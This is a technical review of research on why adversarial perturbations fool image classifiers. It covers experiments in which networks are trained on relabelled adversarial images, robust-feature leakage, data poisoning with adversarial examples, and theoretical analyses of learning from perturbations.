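Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on real datasets. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, compared standard and adversarial training on five collections of small medical images. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 2 to 12 percentage points, and on one collection, PathMNIST, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. But when the PathMNIST test images were blurred, compressed or otherwise corrupted, the adversarially trained network was more accurate than the standard one, at 45.8% against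 24.9%. Usefulness is defined for a particular distribution, so a feature that helps on one set of images can fail on a slightly different set, even without an attacker. The comparison can't show how much of either gap comes from non-robust features, since adversarial training may also change other things about a network.

### Two ways to build a useful, non-robust feature

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what the definition means for linear features, which multiply each input value by a coefficient and add up the results. If a is the list of coefficients, the correlation under attack is

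$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The numerator is how far an attacker can move the total per unit of budget, which for an ℓ∞ budget is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The denominator is the total's standard deviation across ordinary data. A feature is fragile if an attacker can easily move it much further than it normally varies.

Goh applied these definitions to CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs, treating the main directions in which the images vary as features. Fine, high-frequency patterns were both less useful and less robust than coarse ones. No single direction was clearly both useful and non-robust, so Goh combined directions to build features that were.

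One method adds up many weak, fragile features. In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, a single weak feature has a correlation of 0.054, and averaging all 3,072 raises this to 0.95. But the fraction in Goh's formula also rises by a factor of about 17.5, so a budget of 0.054 is enough to bring either correlation down to zero. Averaging therefore makes the feature far more useful but no harder to attack.

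The other method mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose the useful feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the label and an attacker can move it by only 0.1, while the useless feature has a correlation of 0 and the attacker can move it by 5. If the two features are uncorrelated with each other and depend on different pixels, an equal mixture rescaled to a variance of 1 has a correlation of 0.64 with the label, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can move it by 3.6. The mixture is, by definition, a useful, non-robust feature, even though its only predictive part is robust.

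This mixture is a more serious problem for the features account than Goh's comment suggests. The attacker succeeds by changing something irrelevant that the model failed to ignore, which is what the irrelevant-bits account describes. The formal definition therefore covers both explanations, so finding that a model uses "useful, non-robust features" in this sense doesn't show which is right.

Ilyas and colleagues accept the point about the definition, but say their experiments rule out such mixtures. In the relabelling experiment, the new classifiers did well on clean images. If the perturbations had changed only the useless part of a mixture, the predictive part would still have matched the original class. A new classifier trained on the shifted-target dataset, where each class always gets the next class's label, would then have learned to associate the predictive part with the wrong label.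 Ilyas and colleagues conclude that their results support a stronger claim than their definition can express. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, call a more precise framework an important direction for future research, and Goh describes it as an open problem.

### "Data features"

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) use the narrower term "data features" for features that are statistically correlated with the data distribution. They call an adversarial example an "adversarial bug" if it neither adds nor removes such features. Their definition also covers more than two classes. A feature gives one number per class, and its usefulness is the average number it gives to the correct class.

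The new term alone doesn't resolve Nakkiran's objection, because the artificial f′ has the same values as average brightness on all real images and so is just as correlated with the data. Crawford and colleagues expect two properties of perturbations that alter data features, and these do more to answer the objection. Training on the perturbed images with the attacker's labels should help a model classify clean images, and the perturbation should usually survive the random crops, flips and colour changes used in training. A new classifier trained on images with one pixel pushed slightly out of range to reverse f′ would learn nothing from that change about black and white images in general.

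These are tests of what a perturbation does, and they can give intermediate results. Crawford and colleagues accept this and think bugs and perturbations of data features probably lie on a spectrum. By contrast, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) keeps the original definitions and tests whether the features remain useful under other kinds of training.

### Two overlapping clouds of points

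Ilyas and colleagues also study a model in which they can calculate the effect of adversarial training exactly. The inputs form two clouds with the same shape:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y \cdot \mu_*, \Sigma_*)$$

The clouds are centred on μ\* and −μ\*, and the covariance matrix Σ\* describes how widely they spread in each direction. Standard training learns the true centre and covariance, and classifies an input by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The Σ⁻¹ term divides by the variance, so a small difference counts heavily in a direction where the data hardly vary.

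The Mahalanobis distance measures a step in units of the data's typical variation in each direction. The attacker's ℓ2 budget treats every direction equally, so a step that is small in ℓ2 can be large in Mahalanobis distance in directions where the data vary little. Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to this mismatch.

Their theorem about this gives the attacker a penalty for large perturbations instead of a fixed budget. (The printed version penalises the length of the perturbation, but the proof needs its square.) The increase in loss is then proportional to

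$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1 + \frac{1}{C\sigma_i - 1}\right)^2 - d$$

where σᵢ is the variance in direction i and C is the strength of the penalty. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when every direction has the same variance. With C = 4, variances of 1.6 and 0.4 lead to an increase about four times as large as variances of 1 and 1.

The centre μ\* does not appear in this formula, so a direction with low variance adds just as much to the loss if it is unrelated to the label, even though the classifier would give it no weight. The theorem therefore supports the idea that mismatched distances make a model of the data fragile, but it doesn't show that the fragile directions are useful features.

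Adversarial training leaves the learned centre unchanged and replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \frac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \frac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\frac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \frac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which has equal variance in every direction, and λ gets smaller as the budget grows. The formula raises every variance, but the small ones by a much larger factor. The classifier then treats a direction with little real variation as if it were noisy, and relies on it less.

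For example, suppose the centre is at (1, 0.2) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The second direction separates the classes well because 0.2 is two standard deviations, but an attacker can cross that gap with a small step. With λ = 10, perturbations have a typical length of about 0.29, and the learned variances become 1.19 and 0.137.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the two directions | 1 and 20 | 0.84 and 1.46 |
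| Accuracy on clean inputs | 98.7% | 90.8% |
| Distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Angle between the gradient and the line joining the centres | 76° | 49° |

The classifier loses about 8 points of accuracy, and an attacker has to move a typical input more than twice as far. The smaller angle illustrates another of their theorems, that adversarial training improves the worst-case alignment between the gradient and the line joining the two centres. Gao and colleagues use a similar angle to explain fragility.

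The attacker in this model, however, tries to make an input look unlikely for its own class, which it does best by pushing the input further from that class's centre. About half the time, this moves the input away from the other class and makes it easier to classify. The calculation is exact for this attacker, but an attacker who wanted a wrong answer would behave differently.

### Strong, sparse features against weak, dense ones

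These models are linear, and in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the model relies on fragile features because they are more accurate. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse a small non-linear network that can classify almost perfectly with either robust or fragile features. They prove that standard training still leads it to rely on the fragile ones.

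Each input in this setup consists of many patches, like small squares cut from a photograph. A few patches contain a strong signal for the class, such as a cat's ear. The rest contain a weak signal that looks like noise, such as a faint texture. The attacker can change the input enough to replace the weak signal in every patch, but not enough to remove the strong signal.

Early in training, the network learns each kind of feature at a rate that depends on the feature's signal strength in each patch, raised to a power and then summed over the patches. The power is 3 in the main analysis. In the simulation, each input has one strong patch of strength 2 and fifteen weak patches of strength 1. The sums are 2³ = 8 for the strong signal and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the weak one, so the network learns the weak signal faster. Once it classifies the training data correctly, little loss remains to make it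 learn the strong one.

Adversarial training starts the same way. For about the first 150 passes through the simulated data, the network mostly learned the weak signal, and its accuracy under attack stayed at zero. But the attacks kept cancelling the weak signal, so the loss stayed high until the network learned the strong one. Li and Li then tracked training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using images rebuilt to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They found the same general pattern.

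In Ilyas and colleagues' framework, standard training favours neither robust nor non-robust features. In Li and Li's model it favours non-robust ones, but only because they assume that there are enough weak signals. With seven weak patches instead of fifteen, the sums would be 8 for the strong signal and 7 for the weak ones, and the strong signal would have the early advantage. The proof also covers only a two-layer network and an attack that takes a single gradient step, so it shows how a preference for non-robust features could arise in deeper networks but doesn't establish that it does.

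## Training on relabelled adversarial images

The formal definition of a non-robust feature is too broad to settle whether attacks alter patterns that really predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues' main evidence that attacks do this is the relabelling experiment. If perturbations contained only irrelevant bits, or only exploited flaws of one model, a new network trained on the relabelled images should learn nothing that helps it classify ordinary photographs.

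### The procedure

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common type of deep image network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use PGD to perturb the image toward that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class, so that a picture of a cat might have the label "truck".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on clean, correctly labelled images that neither network has seen.

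On CIFAR-10, the attack took 100 steps and limited the perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, a perturbation of that size changes each one by about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale. To a person, the new training set looks like normal photographs with the wrong labels.

The new network can learn from the visible content of each image, from the perturbation, or from both. The test images contain no perturbations, so what it learns from the perturbations can help only if similar patterns also occur in clean images of the target class.

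### Random and shifted targets

In the random-target dataset, each image's target is drawn at random from all the classes, including its own. About a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images therefore keep their correct label, but this doesn't help the new network, because an image labelled "cat" is as likely to show a truck as a cat. A network that relied on visible content would score about 10%.

In the shifted-target dataset, every image is perturbed toward the class after its own and labelled as that class, with the last class shifted to the first. Cats, for example, are labelled "deer", the next class in CIFAR-10. Visible content therefore predicts the training labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it would classify clean cats as deer and score 0% on the test set.

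The table shows accuracy on clean images, including a replication by Crawford and colleagues.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Random-target | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-target | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 networks classified clean images far better than they could have by learning only from the visible content of their training images. This is hard to reconcile with the view that perturbations consist only of irrelevant bits, because learning to associate irrelevant patterns with labels would not help a network classify clean images.

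Crawford and colleagues' random-target result is almost the same as the original, but their shifted-target result is about 10 points lower. This may be because they trained with random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, while Ilyas and colleagues used none of these for the shifted-target set. Such changes may disrupt the perturbations more than the visible content, which would make the model rely more on the visible content, the misleading cue in this set.

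Restricted ImageNet combines 203 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad groups, and 118 of those classes are dogs. If every original class has the same number of test images, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58%, so 64.4% is less impressive than it looks. However, the new network is unlikely to have learned to answer "dog" by default, because the dogs in its training set had another group's label and at most about a tenth of the images were labelled "dog".

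### Two checks on the result

Researchers normally hold back some training images to decide when to stop training. That doesn't work here because the held-back images would also have the wrong labels, so accuracy on them wouldn't predict accuracy on clean images. Ilyas and colleagues therefore report each network's accuracy at the end of training, even if it was higher earlier. To check that they hadn't accidentally tuned their choices to the CIFAR-10 test set, they also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar images. The random-target network scored 55% and the shifted-target network scored 44%.

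As another check, they computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, which should make little use of non-robust features. Perturbations limited to the same small size usually fail to change such a network's prediction. The last column below shows how often the new network labelled a clean image as the next class, as it would if it had learned from the visible content of its training images.

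| Network the attack was aimed at | Random-target, correct | Shifted-target, correct | Shifted-target, next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The new network mostly learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels when the perturbations came from the adversarially trained network. With perturbations from the standard network, it predicted the correct class more than twice as often as any other class. Therefore, not every small, optimised perturbation added before relabelling produces the effect.

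### What the accuracies mean in bits

Fano's inequality converts an accuracy into a minimum amount of information. Suppose someone knows the new network's prediction for a clean image and wants to know the correct label. They could first ask whether the prediction is right. If the network's error rate is e, the answer has an entropy of

$$h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

If the prediction is wrong, they still need to know which of the other nine classes is correct, which takes at most $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. This happens for a fraction e of the images. The label of a CIFAR-10 image has $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits of entropy to begin with, so the prediction must provide at least

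$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \geq \log_2 10 - h(e) - e\log_2 9$$

where Y is the correct label and Ŷ is the prediction.

| Training set | Error rate, e | h(e) | e log₂ 9 | Information, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.047 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 2.90 bits |
| Random-target | 0.367 | 0.95 | 1.16 | 1.21 bits |
| Shifted-target | 0.563 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 0.55 bits |

Crawford and colleagues' accuracies give minimums of 1.16 bits for the random-target set and 0.29 bits for the shifted-target set.

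These are minimums because the formula assumes mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The shifted-target network gives 16.2% of images the next class's label, so its mistakes are uneven. Counting these next-class mistakes separately raises its minimum from 0.55 to 0.64 bits.

The groups in Restricted ImageNet are unequal in size. Because so many of the images are dogs, the label has only about 2.10 bits of entropy, instead of the $\log_2 9$ bits it would have if the nine groups were equal. The minimum is therefore 1.20 bits for the random-target set but only 0.09 bits for the shifted-target set, so the CIFAR-10 result is stronger evidence.

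The figures measure how much the new network's predictions reveal about clean images, not how much information a single perturbation carries. If the original classifier assigns every random-target image to its target class, each perturbed image provides all 3.32 bits about its target, even if the attack exploited a flaw no other model shares. The new network's 1.21 bits depend on patterns it learned from 50,000 images together, which could include patterns too faint to detect in any one perturbation.

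Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether the network gives the classes their correct names. The network trained on shifted-target images from the adversarially trained model was correct only 5.8% of the time. But it predicted the class after the correct one so consistently that its answers contain at least 1.30 bits about the correct label, slightly more than the minimum for the network with 63.3% accuracy. Those bits come mainly from visible content. The evidence for non-robust features is therefore that the new networks give the correct answers, and the bits only measure how much information those answers contain about the label.

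### Leakage of robust features

The random-target experiment has a weakness, because an attack can also shift robust features slightly toward the target. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change by only 0.1. With random labels, the images labelled "cat" are half cats and half dogs, so the feature averages 0 before the attack. After the attack, it averages 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog".

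The difference is small, but it is in the right direction. A network that learned to answer "cat" whenever the feature is positive would classify every clean image correctly, so a weak trace of a robust feature in the training set can produce high test accuracy.

With shifted targets, this can't happen in the same way. All the cats have the label "dog" and a feature value of 0.9, and all the dogs have the label "cat" and a value of −0.9. A network that used the feature would learn to associate positive values with "dog" and negative values with "cat", which is backwards.

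Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much accuracy such traces could produce on CIFAR-10. Goh took the ten linear features of a robust linear classifier, one per class. Because the features are linear, Goh could calculate exactly how far an attacker can move them, and so prove that they are robust. Goh then trained a linear classifier on these ten features alone, using the relabelled datasets. On clean images, it scored 23.5% after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the shifted-target set.

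Goh describes the first figure as 23.5% "out of 88%", but 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result (87.9%). The correct comparison for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. The ten features gain 13.5 points over the 10% expected by chance, about a quarter of the full network's 53.3-point gain. The leakage is therefore more important than Goh's comparison suggests.

The true amount could be higher or lower than a quarter. Goh calls the figure a weak lower bound, because robust features that aren't linear could leak as well. But Goh certified the features against an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, half of what the attack used, so some of them may not count as robust at the larger budget. The full network may also have made little use of these features. Ilyas and colleagues got a similar figure, 25.2%, with perturbations from an adversarially trained network, and that is probably mostly leakage too.

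The 6.81% for the shifted-target set is below chance, so the robust features were misleading, as intended. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on that set.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that the concern is valid and was one of their main reasons for creating the shifted-target dataset. They think the random-target result still shows that PGD alters features of the data, and that a network can learn from images that look mislabelled to people. They use the shifted-target result to support the stronger claim that non-robust features are enough to classify new images, and that a network may rely on them more than on robust ones. Even the lower replication figure of 33.4% is evidence that non-robust features are useful, since a network that learned only from visible content would score close to zero.

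### Medical images and later theory

Mouton and colleagues extended the random-target experiment to their five collections of medical images. They perturbed only the training images that the original network classified correctly, using 100 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained on the perturbed images scored well above chance on all five collections. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 59.24% on PathMNIST (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chance is 50%).

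Fano's inequality lets us compare these results in bits. If the classes are equally common, the PathMNIST network's predictions provide at least 0.97 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the class, and the PneumoniaMNIST network's provide at least 0.31 of a possible 1 bit. The PneumoniaMNIST network is more accurate, but its predictions may provide less information because there are only two classes.

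Mouton and colleagues conclude that the new networks used non-robust features alone. But they didn't run a shifted-target version, so leakage could have contributed to these scores. Such a version would be especially simple for PneumoniaMNIST, because every image would get the other label.

They also tested the new networks on corrupted images, and accuracy fell to just above chance except on PneumoniaMNIST. Doubling the budget used to make the training images slightly raised accuracy on clean images for some collections and lowered it by a larger amount for others, but accuracy stayed well above chance.

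Theoretical work supports the effect in simple networks. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) found that even perturbations of a few pixels can contain enough information about the classes for a network to generalise. *Wide Two-Layer Networks Can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, 2024) extended the theory to wide two-layer networks and any data distribution.

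### The same images with their original labels

If perturbations contain patterns that indicate the target class, training a network on the perturbed images with their original labels should teach it the wrong associations. A picture of a dog perturbed toward "cat" would teach it that some cat patterns mean "dog". This is a form of data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the model performs badly.

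Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found that adversarial examples work very well as poisoned training data. They perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and kept the correct labels. Training a new network on these images instead of the originals reduced its accuracy on clean images from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. Random noise within the same budget lowered accuracy only to 90.52%.

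The network classified 99.99% of its training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images once the perturbations were removed. When Fowl and colleagues perturbed the images in each class toward one fixed target class, the new networks' mistakes followed the expected pattern. For example, a network trained on dogs that had been perturbed toward "cat" classified clean cats as dogs.

They then replaced the original labels with the classes that the attacked network assigned to the perturbed images. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 78.98%, although the images were the same. The low score therefore can't have come from perturbed images being too unusual to learn from. The relabelled score is higher than Ilyas and colleagues' 63.3%, perhaps because the budget allowed perturbations about three and a half times as long in ℓ2 norm.

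When each class has one fixed target, poisoning is the shifted-target experiment with different names for the classes. In the shifted-target set, a cat perturbed toward "deer" has the label "deer", and in the poisoned set the same image has the label "cat". Each label in one set corresponds to exactly one label in the other, so a network can learn the same groups of images from both. Ilyas and colleagues' shifted-target network assigned 16.2% of clean images to the next class, so a network trained on the same images with their original labels should have 16.2% accuracy on clean images. With their larger budget, Fowl and colleagues got 7.25% accuracy in this version of the attack.

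The poisoning result is stronger evidence than it may first appear, because the visible content of the poisoned images agrees with their labels. A network could learn from that content and classify clean images correctly, but in practice the perturbations had more influence on what the networks learned.

Fowl and colleagues also tested whether the new networks were simply copying the original network's boundaries between classes, which they could learn from any images that network had labelled. They used a CIFAR-10 network to label photographs of house numbers, and trained new networks on those. The new networks scored between 30% and 41% on CIFAR-10, compared with 74% to 79% for the same types of network trained on relabelled adversarial images. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But 30% is well above chance, so labels from a trained network can pass on some information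 about the classes even without adversarial perturbations.

In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues perturbed the images in each class toward the class three places later and gave them that class's label. Aeroplanes were labelled "cat", cats "frog" and frogs "truck". They then removed all the pictures of real cats and trained a new network on the rest. It could still recognise clean images of cats, which it had learned to do from the perturbed aeroplanes. It couldn't recognise frogs, because removing the cats had also removed every image labelled "frog". It tended to call them trucks instead, because the pictures of frogs in its training set were labelled "truck". The network had also learned from the images' visible content, and this showed when there were no perturbations to teach it the correct class.

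One proposed use is to protect photographs that people share online by making them useless for training without visibly changing them. In a test on face recognition, accuracy for the protected people fell from 86% to 8%. However, adversarial training largely defeats the method, restoring accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10 data to 83.01%. Perturbations made against an adversarially trained network also worked poorly as poisons, leaving accuracy at 81.79%. Both results fit the features account, because adversarial training discourages a network from using the fragile patterns that the poison depends on.

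## Why a model can learn classes from perturbations alone

In the relabelling experiment, both the perturbations and the labels come from a trained network. Wallace (2019) argues in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that they therefore leak information about what that network has learned, and that the new network learns by recovering this information. Wallace calls this an indirect form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher).

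### Learning from a model's mistakes

Wallace showed that a student network can learn from a teacher network's wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. The teacher trained on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data and reached a test accuracy of 63.1%. It mislabelled 18,768 of the 50,000 training images. Wallace kept only those images, gave them the teacher's wrong labels, and trained a randomly initialized student on them. The student still classified 49.7% of the clean test images correctly.

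The images don't have to come from the same task. Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits and used it to label FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, so that a dress might get the label "8". A student network trained on the clothes with these labels scored 91.04% on real digits. The score rose to 94.5% when Wallace rescaled the clothing images using the mean and variance of MNIST.

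Another test used 32 random points in a square, each randomly assigned to one of two classes. A small teacher network learned all 32 labels. Wallace then perturbed the points until the teacher changed its answers, and trained a student on the perturbed points with the new, wrong labels. The student got 23 of the 32 original labels right. Guessing would get 16 right on average, and at least 23 about 1% of the time. The original labels followed no pattern, so the student must have partly recovered the teacher's decision boundary.

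Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying the teacher's features is what they claim happens, since a student that copied useless patterns would do badly on the test set. They explain Wallace's results the same way. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A student trained on that mistake learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs.

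Wallace's CIFAR-10 result shows that a student can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but it reveals little about what perturbations contain. Wallace selected images that already resembled the wrong class in some way, whereas an attacker has to add the resemblance. Some features in Wallace's images may also be robust, such as a green background, which a small perturbation can't remove.

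In the 32-point test, the student copied the teacher even though there was no useful feature to copy, which shows a limit of the reply. The evidence for useful features is therefore the student's accuracy on new images, not its success in copying the teacher.

Engstrom and colleagues also argue that a teacher's answers aren't necessarily enough to recover a deep network. A linear classifier with d weights can be recovered from about d + 1 labelled points, but deep networks can fit any labelling of their training set, so many different networks are consistent with the same answers. Engstrom and colleagues cite earlier researchers who failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise, and point out that students learn nothing useful from Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations. But a student can do well without matching its teacher exactly. Wallace's digit classifier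 learned from pictures of clothes, so training can find a similar function even when the data allow many others.

### Copying weights and copying features

A student could also imitate its teacher by ending up with similar weights. Subliminal learning in language models may be an example. A teacher with some trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and a student trained on that data acquires the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the student as initially identical to the teacher. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the effect does not appear when the teacher and student come from different starting models.

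The relabelling experiment works even when the student and teacher don't start from the same weights. Wallace's students started from new random weights, and Engstrom and colleagues note that their experiments work across architectures. When Fowl and colleagues trained five architectures on their relabelled images, a DenseNet scored 78.55%, almost as high as the student that shared the teacher's ResNet-18 architecture.

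Fowl and colleagues also tried labelling each image with a full set of class probabilities instead of a single class. Probabilities normally give a student model more information about its teacher, but accuracy fell for four of the five architectures. This is evidence against pure imitation, but it is weak because probabilities computed on perturbed images may be misleading in other ways.

### The linear case

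A linear classifier is simple enough to show exactly what the student learns. Suppose there are n training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1, and the teacher's weights are the sum of the images multiplied by their labels:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The teacher answers with the sign of the weighted sum of a new image's pixels. To push image i toward a target class $t_i$ with an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best an attacker can do is take a step of length ε along w or directly against it:

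$$x_i' = x_i + \varepsilon\, t_i \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

The student trains in the same way on the perturbed images, with the targets as labels. Because $t_i^2 = 1$, its weights are

$$w' = \sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i x_i' = \sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i x_i + n\varepsilon \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

The perturbations for the two targets point in opposite directions, but they reinforce one another because a step against w, multiplied by a label of −1, is a step along w.

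With random targets, the images themselves mostly cancel out. If each has length R, their sum has a typical length of R√n, while the perturbations add up to nε. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

$$\frac{n\varepsilon}{R\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{R} = \frac{0.5 \times \sqrt{50{,}000}}{30} \approx 3.7$$

for numbers close to those of the CIFAR-10 experiment. The student's weights then point within about 15 degrees of the teacher's. Its predictions may match less well, because photographs have a lot in common, such as overall brightness, and the leftover noise can respond to that.

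The calculation doesn't depend on what w represents. The student recovers w whether it is robust or non-robust, and even if the teacher's labels were assigned at random.

If every target is instead the opposite of the original label, so that $t_i = -y_i$, the images no longer cancel. They add up to −w, and the student's weights are

$$w' = w\left(\frac{n\varepsilon}{\|w\|} - 1\right)$$

These point the right way only if ε is greater than ‖w‖/n. This threshold is the length of the average image after multiplying each image by its label, which is half the distance between the two class averages if the classes are equally common. It is also how far, on average, an image lies on the correct side along w. A budget ε above the threshold reverses the correlation between this direction and the label, which makes the feature non-robust. The student therefore learns the right direction only if the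 feature is non-robust.

With a budget of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.25, the feature is non-robust and the student's weights equal w. With a threshold of 2, the feature is robust and the weights are −0.75w, so the student always gives the opposite of the teacher's answer. With random targets, the student would have recovered both features equally well.

This explains why Goh found that robust features leaked with random targets but not with shifted ones, where the steps were too small to outweigh the original images. The calculation also means that Crawford and colleagues overstate their case when they say that only non-robust features predict the labels in the random-target dataset.

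The linear student is either entirely right or entirely wrong on reversed targets, but the real network trained on shifted targets most often gave the correct class and sometimes the next one. A deep network uses many features, and the attack probably reverses only some of them.

Results from simple models can also fail to hold for real images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a linear classifier can reach perfect test accuracy on Gaussian data, however strongly an attacker has perturbed its training data. According to the paper, this result does not carry over to CIFAR-10.

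### A theorem for nearly orthogonal data

Kumano and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with one layer of hidden units. They assume two classes, an unlimited training time and training images that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is close to zero. (The inner product multiplies matching pixels and adds up the results.) Under these conditions, an earlier theorem shows that the network's boundary between classes is linear, with weights

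$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n y_n x_n$$

where every λ is positive. This is the same sum as in the linear case, except that some images count more than others. An attack on this boundary again moves each image along a weighted sum of all the training images.

The student's answer for a new image z is then the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\sum_n \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\left\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\right\|}$$

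where ⟨x, z⟩ is the inner product and the λ′ values come from the student's own training. The left-hand term is the effect of the original images with their new labels. The right-hand term is the effect of the perturbations, and it always has the same sign as the teacher's answer.

With random targets, the left-hand term shrinks faster than the perturbation term as the training set grows. If an image is weakly correlated with all N training images, with d pixel values each, the left-hand term is at most of order d/N, while the perturbation term is of order d/√N. The student therefore agrees with the teacher on most new images once N and d are large enough. The exceptions are images that strongly resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

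If the attacker perturbs random noise instead of photographs, the agreement extends to almost any input. Using noise also removes a possible source of leakage, since a photograph of a frog labelled "horse" might have a real horse in the background.

The assumptions are very strict. If all N training images have the same length, the cosine of the angle between any two must be at most 1/(3N), which is about 0.0003 for 1,000 images. The perturbation budget must also shrink as the training set grows, and Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from normal practice.

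### Recovering coin-toss labels from noise

Kumano and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 images of random noise, each with 10,000 pixels. They labelled the images at random, so there was no pattern to generalise, and trained a network until it had memorised every label. They then generated 10,000 new noise images, perturbed each toward a random target class, and trained a student on these. The student was not trained on the original images, but it gave 99% of them their original labels. A student trained on unperturbed noise scored 50%.

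The 1,000 original labels were chosen by coin toss, so they contained 1,000 bits. Predicting 99% of them correctly requires at least 0.92 bits per label, so given the original images, the perturbed noise must contain about 920 bits about their labels. These bits don't help classify any other image.

These images aren't orthogonal enough for the theorem, so the effect also occurs where the proof doesn't apply. Two random noise images with 10,000 pixels typically have a cosine of about 0.01, roughly thirty times the theorem's limit.

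The simple linear derivation predicts the results well. If the teacher's weights are the plain sum of N labelled noise images and the student trains on n perturbed ones, its accuracy on the original images should be about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{d/N}}{\sqrt{d/(3n) + \varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the denominator, d/(3n) comes from the noise that the perturbations sit on, and ε² comes from the original images interfering with one another in the sum. The table compares this estimate with the measured accuracy for d = 10,000 and a budget of 0.78.

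| Original images, N | Perturbed noise images, n | Linear estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 55% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 66% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 99% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 87% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 79% | 80% |

Each perturbation is a sum over the whole training set, so a single one could in principle carry a lot of information. But the student has to separate it from a noise image with about 74 times its norm, so it needs thousands of examples. Accuracy also falls as the teacher memorises more labels, because each perturbation then has to represent more images within the same size limit.

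### Results on real images

Kumano and colleagues then used ordinary datasets and deeper networks. They also tried sparse attacks, which could change pixels by any amount but were limited to 10 pixels per image on MNIST, 35 on FashionMNIST and 150 on CIFAR-10. Each random target was one of the nine wrong classes. All figures are accuracies on clean test images.

| Attack and target | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
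|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, random target | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| ℓ2, next class | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| Sparse, random target | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| Sparse, next class | 0.71% | 1.31% | 16.8% |
| ℓ2 on noise images | 27.9% | 30.2% | 10.2% |

Most of the evidence that changes to a few pixels can teach a network the classes comes from experiments with random targets, where robust features can leak. When the target was always the next class, networks trained on sparse perturbations had accuracy well below chance on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and only modestly above chance on CIFAR-10.

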